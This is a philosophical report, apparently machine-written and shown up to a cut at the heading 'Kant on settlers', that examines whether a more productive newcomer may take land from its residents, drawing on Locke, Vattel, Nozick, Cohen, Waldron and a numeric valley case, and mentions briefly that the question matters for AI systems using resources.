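# If an Impartial Newcomer Really Would Use the Land Better: Rights, Consequences, Agreement and the Case of AI

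## The question and the assumptions behind it

Colonizers have often defended taking land by claiming that they would use it better than the people already there. European writers on natural law gave this defence its best-known form in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, mainly with North America in mind, and American politicians and judges still used it in the nineteenth. The defence centred on farming. The word *colony* comes from the Latin for a farmer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, colonialism usually involved people moving to a new territory and settling there.

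A common reply to the colonizers' claim that they would use the land better disputes the facts. The land was not empty, many of the people on it farmed, and the colonizers judged the matter in their own favour. All of this can be true, but it suggests that the colonizers' main mistake was about farming. It doesn't settle whether they could permissibly have taken the land without the consent of the people living on it if they really would have used it better and had judged this fairly. Theories of property, rights and welfare give different answers. The answers also matter for artificial intelligence, since AI systems may come to use land, energy and other resources more productively than people do.

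In this report, the *newcomer* is the more productive party who wants the land, and the *residents* are the people who now live on it and make their living from it. *Dispossession* means taking land or resources without the holders' consent, with or without compensation. The *better-use principle* is the claim that someone who would use a resource more productively than its present holder may take it without the holder's consent.

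### The colonial argument

The question draws on *Of Property*, the fifth chapter of the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke believed that God gave the earth to mankind in common, and asked how one person could come to own part of it without first asking everyone else. He answered that a man owns his own labour, and makes a field his by joining that labour to the soil when he tills it. Locke thought nobody could complain of this in the first ages, because as much land, and as good, remained for others. He wrote that God gave the world "to the use of the industrious and rational".

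Locke then estimated that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying in common. He argued that a man who lives off ten enclosed acres, instead of the hundred wild ones he would otherwise need, in effect gives ninety acres back to mankind. He thought the true ratio was nearer a hundred to one, and asked whether a thousand acres of American woodland gave their "needy and wretched inhabitants" as much as ten well-farmed acres in Devonshire. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he wrote that an American king with a large and fertile territory ate, lodged and dressed worse than an English day-labourer, and that great tracts of the earth still lay in common because they exceeded what their inhabitants could use.

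Scholars disagree about how much dispossession Locke meant to permit. In a 1994 passage reproduced in the database For Work / Against Work, Barbara Arneil argued that under his theory nobody could force an American Indian to give up property, and conquest gave the victor no right to it. But she also argued that, in its colonial setting, the theory became a justification for usurping Indian land.

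The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel was more direct in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He calculated that if every nation had chosen to live by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the globe could not feed a tenth of its population at the time. He therefore held that the law of nature obliges every people to cultivate land. He concluded that those who live by hunting or herding "to avoid labour" occupy more territory than they would need if they worked it, and have no reason to complain if other nations, "more industrious and too closely confined", take possession of a part. But he called the conquest of Peru and Mexico, which he counted as civilized empires, a "notorious usurpation". He thought colonies in North America might be lawful if they kept within just bounds, since the people there "rather ranged through than inhabited" the land.

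### Facts and principle

These passages mix claims about the world with a claim about what people may do. The claims about the world are that the residents cultivated little or none of the land, that farming would multiply its yield, that enough would remain for the residents and, in Vattel, that the Europeans were short of room. Even if all of these are true, they don't justify taking the land without a moral premise. President James Monroe supplied one in his *First Annual Message* to Congress in December 1817. He said that the hunter's way of life gives way to denser settlement, and "of right it ought to yield", because the earth was given to mankind to support as many people as it can. He added that no people may withhold from others more than its own support and comfort require. Monroe's premise is a little narrower than the better-use principle because it leaves the residents what they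 need, but both hold that a more productive use takes priority over an existing one.

The factual claims have held up poorly where researchers have checked them. Jane Mt. Pleasant's *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity* (2011) estimates that Iroquois maize farmers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries harvested three to five times more grain per acre than European wheat farmers. Maize has a higher potential yield than wheat, and unploughed fields kept more of their organic matter. After the Iroquois lost their territories at the end of the eighteenth century, American farmers ploughed the same ground, and within fifty years maize yields in five counties of western New York had dropped below thirty bushels an acre. Yields recovered only when farmers learned to offset the damage. Archaeology's *Maize Maintenance* (2024) describes isotope work by John Hart and Susan Winchell-Sweeney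 on kernels from three Mohawk villages, which undermines the old belief that Iroquoian fields wore out every few decades. Estimates of Native yields vary a good deal, and some archaeologists put them much lower than Mt. Pleasant does. These findings also don't test Locke's ratio, which compares a tilled acre with a wild one, but they do show that he and Vattel were wrong to describe these peoples as not farming.

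Would the better-use principle be any more attractive if European farmers had outproduced the Iroquois? On Mt. Pleasant's figures, an Iroquois expedition could have used the principle to claim the wheat fields of Devon. James Madison seems to have seen a problem that doesn't depend on harvest figures. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy, commenting on *Locke's Theory of Just Expropriation and Kelo v. City of New London* (2015), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, reported that Madison rejected the agriculturalists' argument because it made every property right unstable by letting any more efficient farmer claim the land.

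Chief Justice John Marshall kept fact and principle apart for a different purpose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* (1823), usually cited as *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. The plaintiffs traced their title to purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775, and the defendant held under a grant from the United States. Marshall ruled for the defendant, but declined to discuss whether people who farm, trade or manufacture have a right, "on abstract principles", to drive hunters off their land. He based the ruling on conquest, which gives a title that "the courts of the conqueror cannot deny", whatever private persons may think of its original justice. Yet he still offered better use as mitigation, saying that the principles Europeans had applied might find "some excuse, if not justification" in the character and habits of the people they displaced,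 and that to leave the tribes in possession was to leave the country a wilderness.

The economist John Quiggin, in *Locke's theory of just expropriation*, the same 2015 post on his own site, also separated the principle from the facts. He found Locke's reasoning at work in *Kelo v. City of New London*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a city to force homeowners to sell for a redevelopment scheme. In a footnote, he granted the facts the Court had assumed and endorsed the principle that governments create property rights and may reallocate them when society benefits. But he doubted those facts, because in his experience such schemes let monetary benefits override the value of people's attachment to their homes, which is real but hard to measure. His principle is about governments, however, and a newcomer is not the residents' government, so someone could agree with Quiggin about New London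 and still deny that a stranger may do the same.

### What to assume about the newcomer

Quiggin grants the principle but questions the facts. To test the principle, we need to assume instead that the facts favour the newcomer as much as possible without giving a separate justification for taking the land.

This report assumes that the newcomer produces more from the land, by a standard that the residents could accept. They could not accept Locke's standard, which compared an American acre with an English one by asking what an Indian's yearly benefit from it would fetch if it were valued and sold in England. He answered that it might not be worth a penny, against five pounds for the English acre. But if nobody in a market wants what the residents get from their land, its price there will be zero, however much the residents value it. An acceptable standard has to count everything the residents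 would consider a loss, including a burial ground or a way of life as well as food. Accepting such a standard does not commit them to accepting that the newcomer may take the land, since they may agree that the newcomer would gain more than they would lose and still want to stay.

The newcomer also judges all this without bias. Locke thought it unreasonable for people to judge their own cases, because self-love makes them partial, and he gave this as a reason for having governments. A newcomer free of self-love removes the worry about partiality but does not settle who has the authority to decide. Vattel, writing about trade, held that if I refuse without good reason to sell you something you want and I do not need, I fail in my duty, but you must put up with it, because I am the one who judges whether I need it, and you have no right to determine whether I judge well or ill. This seems to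 conflict with his account of the hunters, whose needs he was willing to judge for them. He avoided the contradiction only by denying that they truly possessed the land they ranged over, so his argument from better use depended on an argument about title.

Finally, the newcomer is not in greater need than the residents. Vattel's Europeans were "too closely pent up at home", and need has moral force of its own. Many people who reject the better-use principle would let a starving man take a loaf from a full pantry, whether or not he could do more with it than its owner. If the newcomer were desperate, people might judge in its favour for that reason alone. With need equal on both sides, only the difference in productivity could support that judgment.

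These assumptions do not settle who receives the gain. Locke credited his ninety acres to "mankind", and in the Crooked Timber discussion the philosopher Chris Bertram pointed out that on this official account everyone gains, because a hunter who turns farmer frees land for the rest. Quiggin replied drily that by the same reasoning people evicted to make way for a shopping precinct ought to be grateful. The assumptions also do not settle what happens to the residents, who might starve, move somewhere tolerable, or end up richer than before.

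Newcomers can also buy land, and historically some did. Vattel praised the Puritans of New England and William Penn for buying land that, on his theory, they were entitled to occupy anyway. The agreed facts before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* included a 1773 sale of land by the Illinois for goods or money worth $24,000, after a month of public conferences with sworn interpreters. Where buying is possible, a newcomer who takes land without asking has passed up an alternative, and is in a different position from one who asked and was refused.

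### What an idealized case can show

Nobody has met such a newcomer, but imagining one has a limited use in sorting objections to dispossession. If dispossession still seems wrong when every factual claim about the newcomer is granted, then the historical cases were wrong for at least one reason that doesn't depend on how productive the land became. Evidence that a colony really did raise yields tenfold would not excuse it. If dispossession turns out to be permissible, it is permissible only for takers who satisfy the assumptions. Locke's contemporaries did not satisfy them, because they valued American land at English prices and judged their own case, so the argument would not justify their taking the land.

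We cannot find out whether the assumptions hold by imagining the case. A party that sincerely believes it is more productive and perfectly fair is in the same position as many colonizers who used the argument. A rule that allowed such parties to act on their belief would differ from the better-use principle and would need its own defence, which would have to take into account the cases where the belief was mistaken.

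We should also be somewhat suspicious of our reactions to the case. Readers know that newcomers in the past were usually biased, so they may still half-expect bias when told to suppose an unbiased newcomer, and their sense that taking the land is wrong may be a response to that expectation. Fixed numbers help a little because they let us change one feature at a time and see whether the judgment changes, but they cannot make readers believe that the newcomer is unbiased.

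### The valley case

A valley supports 100 residents, each with a well-being of 10. Another 100 people, the newcomers, live outside it, also at 10 each. If the residents have to leave without compensation, they fall to 4 each, a total loss of 600. With the land, the newcomers rise to 50 each before they pay any compensation, a total gain of 4,000. The gain is between six and seven times the loss, less than Locke's ten to one. Well-being here covers everything that makes a life go well for the person living it, so the six points each resident loses already include what the home meant to them.

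| Version | Each resident | Each newcomer | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 10 | 10 | none |
| A: no compensation | 4 | 50 | +3,400 |
| B: residents restored | 10 | 44 | +3,400 |
| C: residents better off than before | 20 | 34 | +3,400 |
| D: residents refuse every price | 10 if the newcomers accept the refusal; otherwise as in A, B or C | 10 if they accept it; otherwise as in A, B or C | none, or +3,400 |

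Versions A, B and C differ only in how the two groups share the gain. In B the newcomers give the residents 600, which returns them to where they started. In C they give 1,600, and the residents end up with twice what they had. Any transfer between 600 and 4,000 would leave neither group worse off than before, so many bargains are possible. The total is the same in A and C, so a judgment that condemns A and allows C must depend on how the residents fare.

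In version D the residents have turned down every offer from the newcomers, including some that would have doubled the residents' well-being. The figures are right by stipulation, although in real life such refusals would often prove them wrong. The residents refuse for some reason other than their own good. They may think they owe the valley to their ancestors, or simply that it is theirs and not for sale. The newcomers must then either go without the land or take it against an express refusal, with or without compensation.

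A dispersed version keeps the total gain and loss the same but spreads the gain over more people. Four thousand newcomers gain 1 each, while the same 100 residents lose 6 each. Taking 0.15 from each newcomer would be enough to restore the residents to 10. Without that compensation, a few people each lose a lot while many more each gain a little.

For simplicity, well-being in the figures is directly transferable, so a newcomer who gives up six points gives a resident exactly six. In reality, people hand over money, food or land, and the same goods do more for some recipients than for others. Some losses may be impossible to make up for with goods, in which case version B could never come about, however much the newcomers gave. The figures also place both groups on one scale, and some philosophers would dispute that this can be done.

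### The theories in brief

In Lockean theories of title, the question is who owns the valley. Lockeans hold that people can come to own land by labouring on it, usually subject to the *Lockean proviso*, the condition that taking something for oneself must not leave others worse off. They disagree about what "worse off" should be measured against.

Theories of rights as *side constraints* hold that rights limit what others may do to a person, and that these limits do not lift merely because crossing them would produce more good. On the *threshold view*, such a limit gives way once the good at stake is large enough.

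*Consequentialism* is the view that acts or rules are right according to the value of their results, impartially assessed.

*Contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it.

*Contractarianism*, despite the similar name, starts from self-interest. It holds that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would rationally agree on, so what each party could get without an agreement matters a great deal.

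## Does better use give a title to land?

Nobody made the valley, so when the residents keep other people off it, it seems fair to ask them for a reason. They can say that the valley feeds them. The newcomers can reply that it would feed them too, and that there would be much more food to share if they used the land. Many defenders of private property argue that land should have owners because owners look after it and make it produce more. If that is what justifies owning land, then whoever would make it produce the most seems to have a good claim to it.

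This is probably the best argument that use bears on ownership. Most of its parts come from Locke, though he didn't put them together in quite this way. His account of how land becomes property has several steps, and the newcomers can rely on only some of them.

### Locke's steps

Locke starts from common ownership, by which he means that everyone may hunt, gather and settle without needing everyone else's consent. He remarks that if people had needed the consent of all mankind to pick an apple, they would have starved in the midst of plenty. At this stage of the argument, the newcomers are as free to use the valley as the residents are. They may come in and plant a field beside the residents' own, but their greater skill gives them no greater right to the land.

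In Locke's account, labour turns common things into private ones. He estimates that it accounts for nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. This estimate covers labour that somebody has already done, and the newcomers have so far only planned to work in the valley. It therefore gives them no credit yet, though it seems to favour productive people because it makes land in its natural state worth very little. Locke also writes that a later arrival "ought not to meddle with what was already improved by another's Labour", and he makes no exception for someone who would improve it more.

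The answer then depends on which kinds of labour give a right to the land itself. In Locke's examples, the Indian who kills a deer owns the deer, and a man chasing a hare has already begun to own the hare, but neither owns the forest. A man comes to own land when he tills, plants or improves it. On this view, residents who hunt own the animals they catch but not the valley. A better user could therefore gain a right to the valley, but only because the residents do not own it.

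Locke also limits property by forbidding waste. A man may take as much as he can use before it spoils, and the rest belongs to others. If the grass on enclosed land rots or the crop perishes ungathered, the owner loses his claim and anyone else may take the field. This rule helps the newcomers only if the residents let things rot, and hunters who eat what they kill do not. But Locke also uses "waste" in its ordinary English sense of land without tillage, pasture or planting, and he says that such land yields "little more than nothing". A wood where people hunt all year is waste in this sense even though nothing in it spoils. Confusing the two senses makes the colonial argument much more persuasive.

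The next condition is that "enough, and as good" must remain for others. Locke compares taking land to drinking from a river, where nobody can complain if a man takes a long drink, because the whole river is still there. The valley is different because both groups want all of it. As Locke wrote it, the condition rules out version A. To satisfy it, the newcomers would have to find the residents another valley as good as this one.

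The remaining step in Locke's argument is that the cultivator in effect gives ninety acres back to mankind. This is the only step at which the amount produced matters, and the one a modern defender of better use will want. Locke uses it to answer the worry that enclosure leaves less for everyone else. If it succeeds, it removes an objection to taking land that was already open to the taker, but it doesn't make land open. A man who seized his neighbour's wheat field and multiplied its yield by ten would also add to the common stock, and Locke's remark about meddling would still apply to him.

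Kogelmann and Ogden (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, make the point about the common stock more precise by modelling households of unequal ability that claim unowned land over several periods. They compare a rule that sets little or no limit on claims with one that allows each of *n* households 1/*n* of the land. In the short run the loose rule leaves less for households that could claim land only later, but early owners invest in the land and improve it. Over a long enough horizon every household does better under the loose rule, even if a single household claims everything at the start, and no feasible compensation scheme makes the equal-shares rule do as well. This is a serious challenge to the view that strict limits on taking land help the people left without it. But the land in the model has no previous holders, and the gains may arrive long after the losses, too late to support a resident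 driven from the valley.

### Whether the land must be unowned

On this reading, a better user can displace an existing one only where the existing user does not own the land. Quiggin reads Locke less restrictively, taking the paragraph about the industrious and rational to mean that since God gave us land to improve, it belongs to those who improve it. This fits the paragraph's opening better than the rest, where Locke says that labour was to be the industrious man's title, and that a man with land as good still open to him should leave his neighbour's alone. Quiggin is more convincing when he says that a Lockean defence of established property depends on there being a frontier, because it is harder for Locke to turn the latecomer away when there is no spare land elsewhere.

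Locke's treatment of English commons also suggests that his argument applies only to unowned land. He reckoned that these commons produced far less than enclosed fields. Yet he holds that nobody may enclose any part without the consent of all the other commoners, because the law of the land left the commons open by agreement and they are the joint property of a country or a parish. He adds that the land left after an enclosure would be worth less to the commoners than the whole had been. Residents who hold a valley together under their own rules closely resemble English villagers. To treat them differently, Locke has to deny that they have any such agreement, and he limits his rule against enclosure to countries with government, money and commerce.

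Bishop (1997), in *Locke's Theory of Original Appropriation and the Right of Settlement*, argues that by Locke's own standards Native Americans owned North America when Europeans arrived. On his account, looking after a hunting ground can give a title to it, and any level of care is enough. He also notes that Nicholas Griffin, in a later dispute over David Gauthier's defence of settlement, suggested that the real subject is expropriation rather than first acquisition. If Bishop is right about the hunting grounds, Griffin's suggestion applies to Locke as well.

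If Locke's conditions on acquiring land still apply after it has an owner, an owner who uses it poorly might lose it. Bishop cites C. B. Macpherson for the view that the conditions restrict only original acquisition. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Locke and Limits on Land Ownership*, holds that the duty to leave as much and as good for others is permanent, and that all property stays subject to a test of productivity. Of the readings of Locke discussed here, hers gives the most support to a claim based on better use. But she concludes that the community has partial control over how its members use land, which does not give control to a newcomer from outside the community.

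### Efficiency as one factor

More recent writers have asked whether efficient use supports a claim to territory, which differs from property in land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* explains that political philosophers mostly treat territory as the area over which someone has legitimate jurisdiction. The newcomers might want to own the valley's fields, govern the valley, or both, and an argument for one may not support the other.

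Meisels (2002), in *‘A Land without a People’*, defends a moderate version of the efficiency argument from a liberal standpoint. She holds that beneficial use bears morally on who rightfully owns land, but that it is only one consideration and has limits. This seems reasonable when two peoples both have a history in a place and one of them drained its marshes and built its towns. Her argument gives the newcomers much less support, because it concerns how people have already used land, and the newcomers have not yet used the valley. Past use, if it counts, supports the residents' claim.

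Meisels was replying to Margaret Moore, who opposes giving efficiency any place in reasoning about territory. In a later paper, *Justice and Colonialism* (2016), Moore argues that philosophers have neglected the taking of land as a serious wrong of settler colonialism because they use one word for many kinds of alien rule. She also rejects the view that colonialism was unjust only because of how colonizers practised it, since she thinks this view can't explain our conviction that colonial rule wrongs people however the rulers go about it. Her argument concerns rule, but if we extend it to land, the settlers' productivity becomes irrelevant, because how well they farmed is part of how they practised colonialism. A defender of better use could object that Moore starts from the conviction in dispute. She does, but the defender also relies on a conviction, that more output can justify taking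 land other people live on.

Kolers (2017), in *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, sets out the efficiency argument more fully and thinks it has two fatal problems. In his version, the argument begins with a world in which no one is born with a special claim to any particular place. Since land is moderately scarce, a group may keep others off part of it only if it uses that part wisely and leaves nobody worse off. The group must therefore have made the land more valuable.

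One problem is that the argument requires a line between use and waste. Locke's requirement of enclosure and cultivation favours European habits, so later writers have proposed less demanding tests. Kolers reports that David Miller asks whether a people has increased the territory's material value, Meisels whether it has built infrastructure, and A. John Simmons whether it has made the place part of its morally permissible projects. Kolers thinks these writers face a dilemma. If a nomadic people's way of living counts as waste, others may dispossess it, even if this ends its livelihood. If it counts as use, almost anything counts, and efficiency no longer excludes anyone. He adds that people who blow the tops off mountains for coal or contaminate the soil with uranium tailings would also pass a less demanding test.

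An outsider can easily misjudge whether land is being used. The Nukak of the Colombian Amazon move camp often, and the edible waste they leave behind grows into patches of food plants. Someone who comes across such a patch may think it grew without human help and that the forest around it is unused, when the Nukak's movements produced the patch.

The valley case stipulates that the residents accept the standard by which the newcomers produce more, so it avoids this part of the difficulty, but it doesn't avoid the problem with common ownership. Kolers argues that once we suppose the whole earth belongs to everyone, we need a single measure to show outsiders that they lose nothing by staying out, and economic output is the obvious candidate. He denies that we should start from common ownership. Within limits, he thinks, the best use of a place depends on who has a right to it, so we can't settle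 who has the right by first working out the best use. For example, whether a room is better as a nursery or a workshop depends on whose house it is.

Kolers would judge territorial claims by *plenitude*. A people has a valid claim to a place if it knows and organizes the place so that it is full by the people's own standard, and can keep it that way indefinitely. One might turn his dilemma against him, because a group that sets its own standard may meet it too easily. He answers that outsiders can at least see whether a group has a sustainable plan for the place. Under his test, two groups can have valid claims to the same area, and a larger harvest does not decide between them.

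### The third group

Suppose the better-use principle is correct. The newcomers take the valley and rise to 50 each. Then a third group arrives that would reach 60 on the same land. By the same principle, it may take the valley from the newcomers, and a fourth group may later take it from the third. Madison objected to this instability.

None of these groups has what people usually mean by a title, because an owner can keep strangers out even if their plans for the land are better than his. Under the better-use principle, the newcomers hold the valley only until someone else would use it better. They can't use the principle to evict the residents and then claim permanent ownership against everyone else.

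Still, the principle is coherent. Newcomers who would leave peacefully when a better user came could accept it sincerely, and some readers may see nothing wrong with land changing hands this way. Land also changes hands in markets, although there the seller agrees and is paid. But people who expect to lose their land have less reason to improve it. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a better user turns up. Someone who plants an orchard that takes ten years to bear has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of still being there for the first crop. A defender of the principle could require a large margin, such as a gain at least five times the loss. This would slow the turnover, and the newcomers in the valley would still qualify. But no holder would have a secure claim, because a sufficiently productive stranger could always arrive.

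A simpler remedy is to let use matter only when land first acquires an owner. After that, the owner keeps it even if someone else would use it better. This stops the series of takings, and it is close to what Locke says about improved land. But it leaves little of the newcomers' argument. If hunting and gathering count as use, the residents already own the valley. If only tillage counts, the hunters have never owned it and the newcomers may become its first owners, which was roughly Vattel's position. Either way, a mediocre farmer would have as good a claim as the best one, so it doesn't matter how much more the newcomers would produce. Higher productivity would decide who gets the land only in unusual cases, such as when two parties reach an empty valley on the same day, and even then they might divide it.

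### Cohen's two farmers

The limited version also has a weakness, since it rewards whoever gets there first. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen made this objection to Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of strong property rights. Nozick allows people to acquire unowned things if nobody else ends up worse off than they would have been had the thing stayed in general use. The person who takes it can make up for what others lose by bringing them other benefits.

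Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, imagined a world in which two people, A and B, live off the same land. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it and B gets *n*. A then takes all the land, or enough of it that B can't live on the rest, and offers B a wage of *n* + *p* to work there, which B has little choice but to accept. Because A organizes the work well, A ends up with *m* + *q*, where *q* is larger than *p*, and *p* is zero or more. Cohen compared this outcome with what would have happened had B taken the land instead. The numbers in brackets below are only an illustration, with *m* and *n* at 10, *p* at 2 and *q* at 6. The further gains *r* and *s*, which a better organizer would bring, are 2 and 3.

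| Who takes the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both go on using it | *m* (10) | *n* (10) |
| A | *m* + *q* (16) | *n* + *p* (12) |
| B, if B organizes as well as A | *m* + *p* (12) | *n* + *q* (16) |
| B, if B organizes better | *m* + *q* + *r* (18) | *n* + *p* + *s* (15) |
| B, if B lacks A's talent | *m* (10) | *n* (10) |

A's taking satisfies Nozick's condition in every case, because B never gets less than the 10 bushels B got when the land was used in common. Yet if B is equally good at organizing, A is ahead only because A acted first, perhaps because B held back out of regard for A. If B is the better organizer, both would have had more wheat if B had owned the land, but A may still keep B out. Cohen adds that Nozick's condition is still met if A takes the land and pays B the same wage to design the division of labour, even though B then produces the whole improvement.

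So Nozick compares a taking only with common use, not with ownership by whoever would use the land best. This is awkward for anyone who defends property by its productivity, because their defence would protect a bad owner against a better one. Cohen doesn't conclude from this that the better organizer should have the land. He says that if we compare a taking with every reasonable alternative, somebody will nearly always have done better under one of them, so hardly any system of property could pass. If so, the fact that someone would have run the land better is too common to give that person a title.

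Cohen also questions the assumption that the land begins with no owner. It might instead belong to both parties jointly, so that neither may divide it without the other's agreement. If two people jointly own a house, one of them can't wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if the remaining two-thirds is worth more than the other's share in the whole was. Likewise, B may refuse A's scheme even if B is a hopeless organizer and would gain from it, and so can bargain for a larger part of the harvest. In the valley, Nozick's condition would let the newcomers take land that the residents had used but nobody owned, so long as the residents got back to 10, as in version B, whereas residents who owned the land jointly could refuse or hold out for a share of the other 3,400.

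Philosophers who accept Cohen's criticism of Nozick have responded to it in opposite ways. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* grants, for the sake of argument, that Nozick's proviso is impossible to satisfy, and defends Jan Narveson's view that first acquisition needs no proviso. On that view, the residents have title to the valley if they came first and did whatever acquisition requires. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* keeps a demanding proviso and concludes that nobody has ever appropriated any natural resource. On this view, the residents would have no title to the valley, but the newcomers could not acquire one by farming it.

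### Need and fair shares

People who own land can still owe some of it to others. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, describes a plain where several groups each have a waterhole. While there are enough for all, each group may keep the others away from its own. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except one. Waldron argues that the group holding it, despite having acquired it legitimately, may no longer exclude its neighbours and may have to ration the water so that everyone in the area gets what they need.

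Waldron then changes the story so that, before the drought, one group forces its way to a second group's waterhole out of greed, while keeping its own waterhole to itself. This is unjust. When the drought comes and the intruders' own waterhole fails, they become entitled to share the water they had been using wrongfully. Waldron says that circumstances have *superseded* the injustice.

The newcomers in the valley case are like the intruders before the drought, because they have somewhere to live and are as well off as the residents. They might get three times the crop from each bucket of water, but Waldron's argument doesn't depend on who uses the water better. In his argument, people gain a claim to the water because they would otherwise go thirsty, and they gain only a share of it, so the group that owned the waterhole keeps drinking from it.

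Waldron does mention productivity when he discusses New Zealand. Among the changes since 1840, he lists a population about twenty times larger and farming methods that have transformed what the land yields. He argues that, given these changes, justice may not now require the land to revert to its original holders, though he still regards much of the early acquisition as unjust. In a third version of the waterhole story, the intruders have settled so far from other water that their infant children would die on the journey back, and Waldron thinks the children have a claim to stay. This reasoning poses some danger to the valley's residents, because newcomers who seized the valley might likewise come to need it, although that would not have made it permissible to seize it.

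Anna Stilz, a political theorist, bases the right to stay in a place on the lives people have built there. As she explains to Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, work, worship and friendships are often tied to a location, so removing people can wreck plans central to their lives. They therefore have a right of *occupancy*, which includes a claim not to be moved and a claim to return. This right gives them less power to keep others out than full ownership would. In her book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Stilz limits it further with a *fair-use proviso*. Roughly, people may hold a place only if this leaves others the space they need for their own basic interests, including a livelihood and somewhere to carry on the practices they care about.

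People with nowhere tolerable to live can appeal to this proviso, and the residents may then have to make room for them. Such cases may soon be common. *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice* cites World Bank modelling in which more than 216 million people could have to migrate by 2050 without prompt action on the climate. Their claim would not depend on farming better than their hosts. The newcomers in the valley case, by contrast, already have a place where they can live as well as the residents do. Their wish to produce more is not a basic interest that the proviso covers, and granting it would destroy the lives the residents have built around the valley. Stilz makes a similar point about government when she asks why, if ruling justly were enough to give a state its territory, a just state couldn't extend its borders simply by extending its rule.

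Equal-shares theories hold that natural resources belong to everyone equally. On Hillel Steiner's version, as Kogelmann and Ogden describe it, each person may claim an equal portion of raw natural resources and no more. If the newcomers were crowded onto a small part of the available land, they could claim their portion however badly they farmed. On Michael Otsuka's version, people whose physical or mental constitution would leave them worse off with an equal share have a greater claim to resources. This conflicts with the better-use principle, because getting less out of land can be a reason for having more of it.

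The economist Nicolaus Tideman, in *Land Rights of Aboriginal Peoples*, applies the idea to a small population on a large territory. He imagines someone from a developed society asking a nomad why the nomads should have more land per head. The nomad replies that land is only part of what people start life with, and that the comparison should also count the questioner's twelve years of free schooling and the benefit of technologies that don't help nomads. If the nomads still come out ahead, the developed society must share its land rents equally, stop its population growing and recover wealth that people made by taking land unjustly before it asks the nomads to live on less land. Tideman thinks a crowded society that had done all this could occasionally have a good claim, but that it is unlikely.

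On Tideman's view, productivity can still support a claim to land indirectly. He accepts that those who can use land best may possess it, as long as everyone shares the rent, meaning what the land itself would fetch each year. The more the newcomers could do with the valley, the more rent they could afford to pay, and the larger the residents' share of the world's resources appears to be. Very productive newcomers could therefore make the residents appear to have more than their share, even if the newcomers lacked nothing. But his comparison also includes the newcomers' education and technology. If these are what would take them from 10 to 50, they count as part of what the newcomers already have and weaken their claim to more land.

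## Rights as side constraints

Even if the residents have a right to the valley, the newcomers can ask why that right should prevent so much good. When someone breaks a promise because they stopped to help at a car crash, hardly anyone thinks they should have driven past. If something more important can justify breaking a promise, perhaps it can also justify overriding a right to land, and 3,400 points of well-being may seem important enough.

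People who think of rights as side constraints reply that a gain of this kind, however fairly the newcomers have measured it, can't justify taking the land. They accept every figure in the valley case but still conclude that the newcomers must stay out.

### Constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One is to aim to minimize total violations, giving more weight to graver ones. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it has the structure of utilitarianism but minimizes rights violations instead of maximizing happiness. This goal can require people to violate rights themselves. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Punishing a man known to be innocent would violate his rights, but the goal requires it because the punishment would calm the mob and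 prevent many more violations.

A side constraint limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He must first rule out every option that would violate another person's rights, and may then choose among the rest on whatever grounds he likes. For example, he may not punish an innocent man to stop a mob from violating other people's rights, though he may try to stop the mob in other ways.

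The two views agree about the valley case as it stands. Taking the land violates the residents' rights and prevents no other violation, so someone who wanted only to minimize violations would also leave the residents alone. The views disagree if we add that raiders are about to drive 300 people out of three other valleys, and will give up the plan if the newcomers clear this valley for them. Minimizing violations then requires evicting 100 people to prevent 300 evictions, which the side constraint still forbids.

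### Separate persons

Nozick saw that if violations are so bad, it can look irrational to refuse to commit one in order to prevent several. He answered that a person can have good reason to accept a burden for a greater benefit, but that this reasoning does not extend to a society. Someone who puts up with the dentist now to avoid worse pain later is the one who avoids that pain. When some people bear a burden for the sake of others, nobody gets both the burden and the benefit, and there is no larger being, called society, whose gain makes up for its loss. Nozick thought that sacrificing someone in this way fails to respect the fact "that his is the only life he has".

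In version A, each resident loses 6 and each newcomer gains 40. We get the 3,400 only by adding these gains and losses together, and no one person receives it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that Nozick dismisses utilitarianism too easily, because utilitarians need not believe that society is one large person. They can hold that it is always rational to reduce total harm, whoever bears it, and that a visit to the dentist is just the case in which one person bears all of it. To answer this, Nozick has to insist that a benefit can make up for a harm only when the same person receives both.

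Even if Nozick is right that the newcomers' gain doesn't make up for the residents' loss, he has shown only that the residents may have no reason to volunteer for it. It doesn't yet follow that the newcomers wrong them by imposing it. For that, Nozick also has to claim that respect for separate people means not forcing such losses on them. Many readers will find this plausible, but someone can reject it and still accept that people are separate.

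The newcomers might also say that they don't use the residents. Punishing the innocent man calms the mob, but the residents contribute nothing to the newcomers' plan, which would go more smoothly if the valley were empty. This is true, so Nozick's comparison between people and tools fits the valley rather badly. But the principle he relies on rules out sacrificing people as well as using them, and version A makes the residents worse off so that the newcomers can be better off. Being an obstacle rather than a tool doesn't seem to give the residents less reason to object.

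### Kant on settlers

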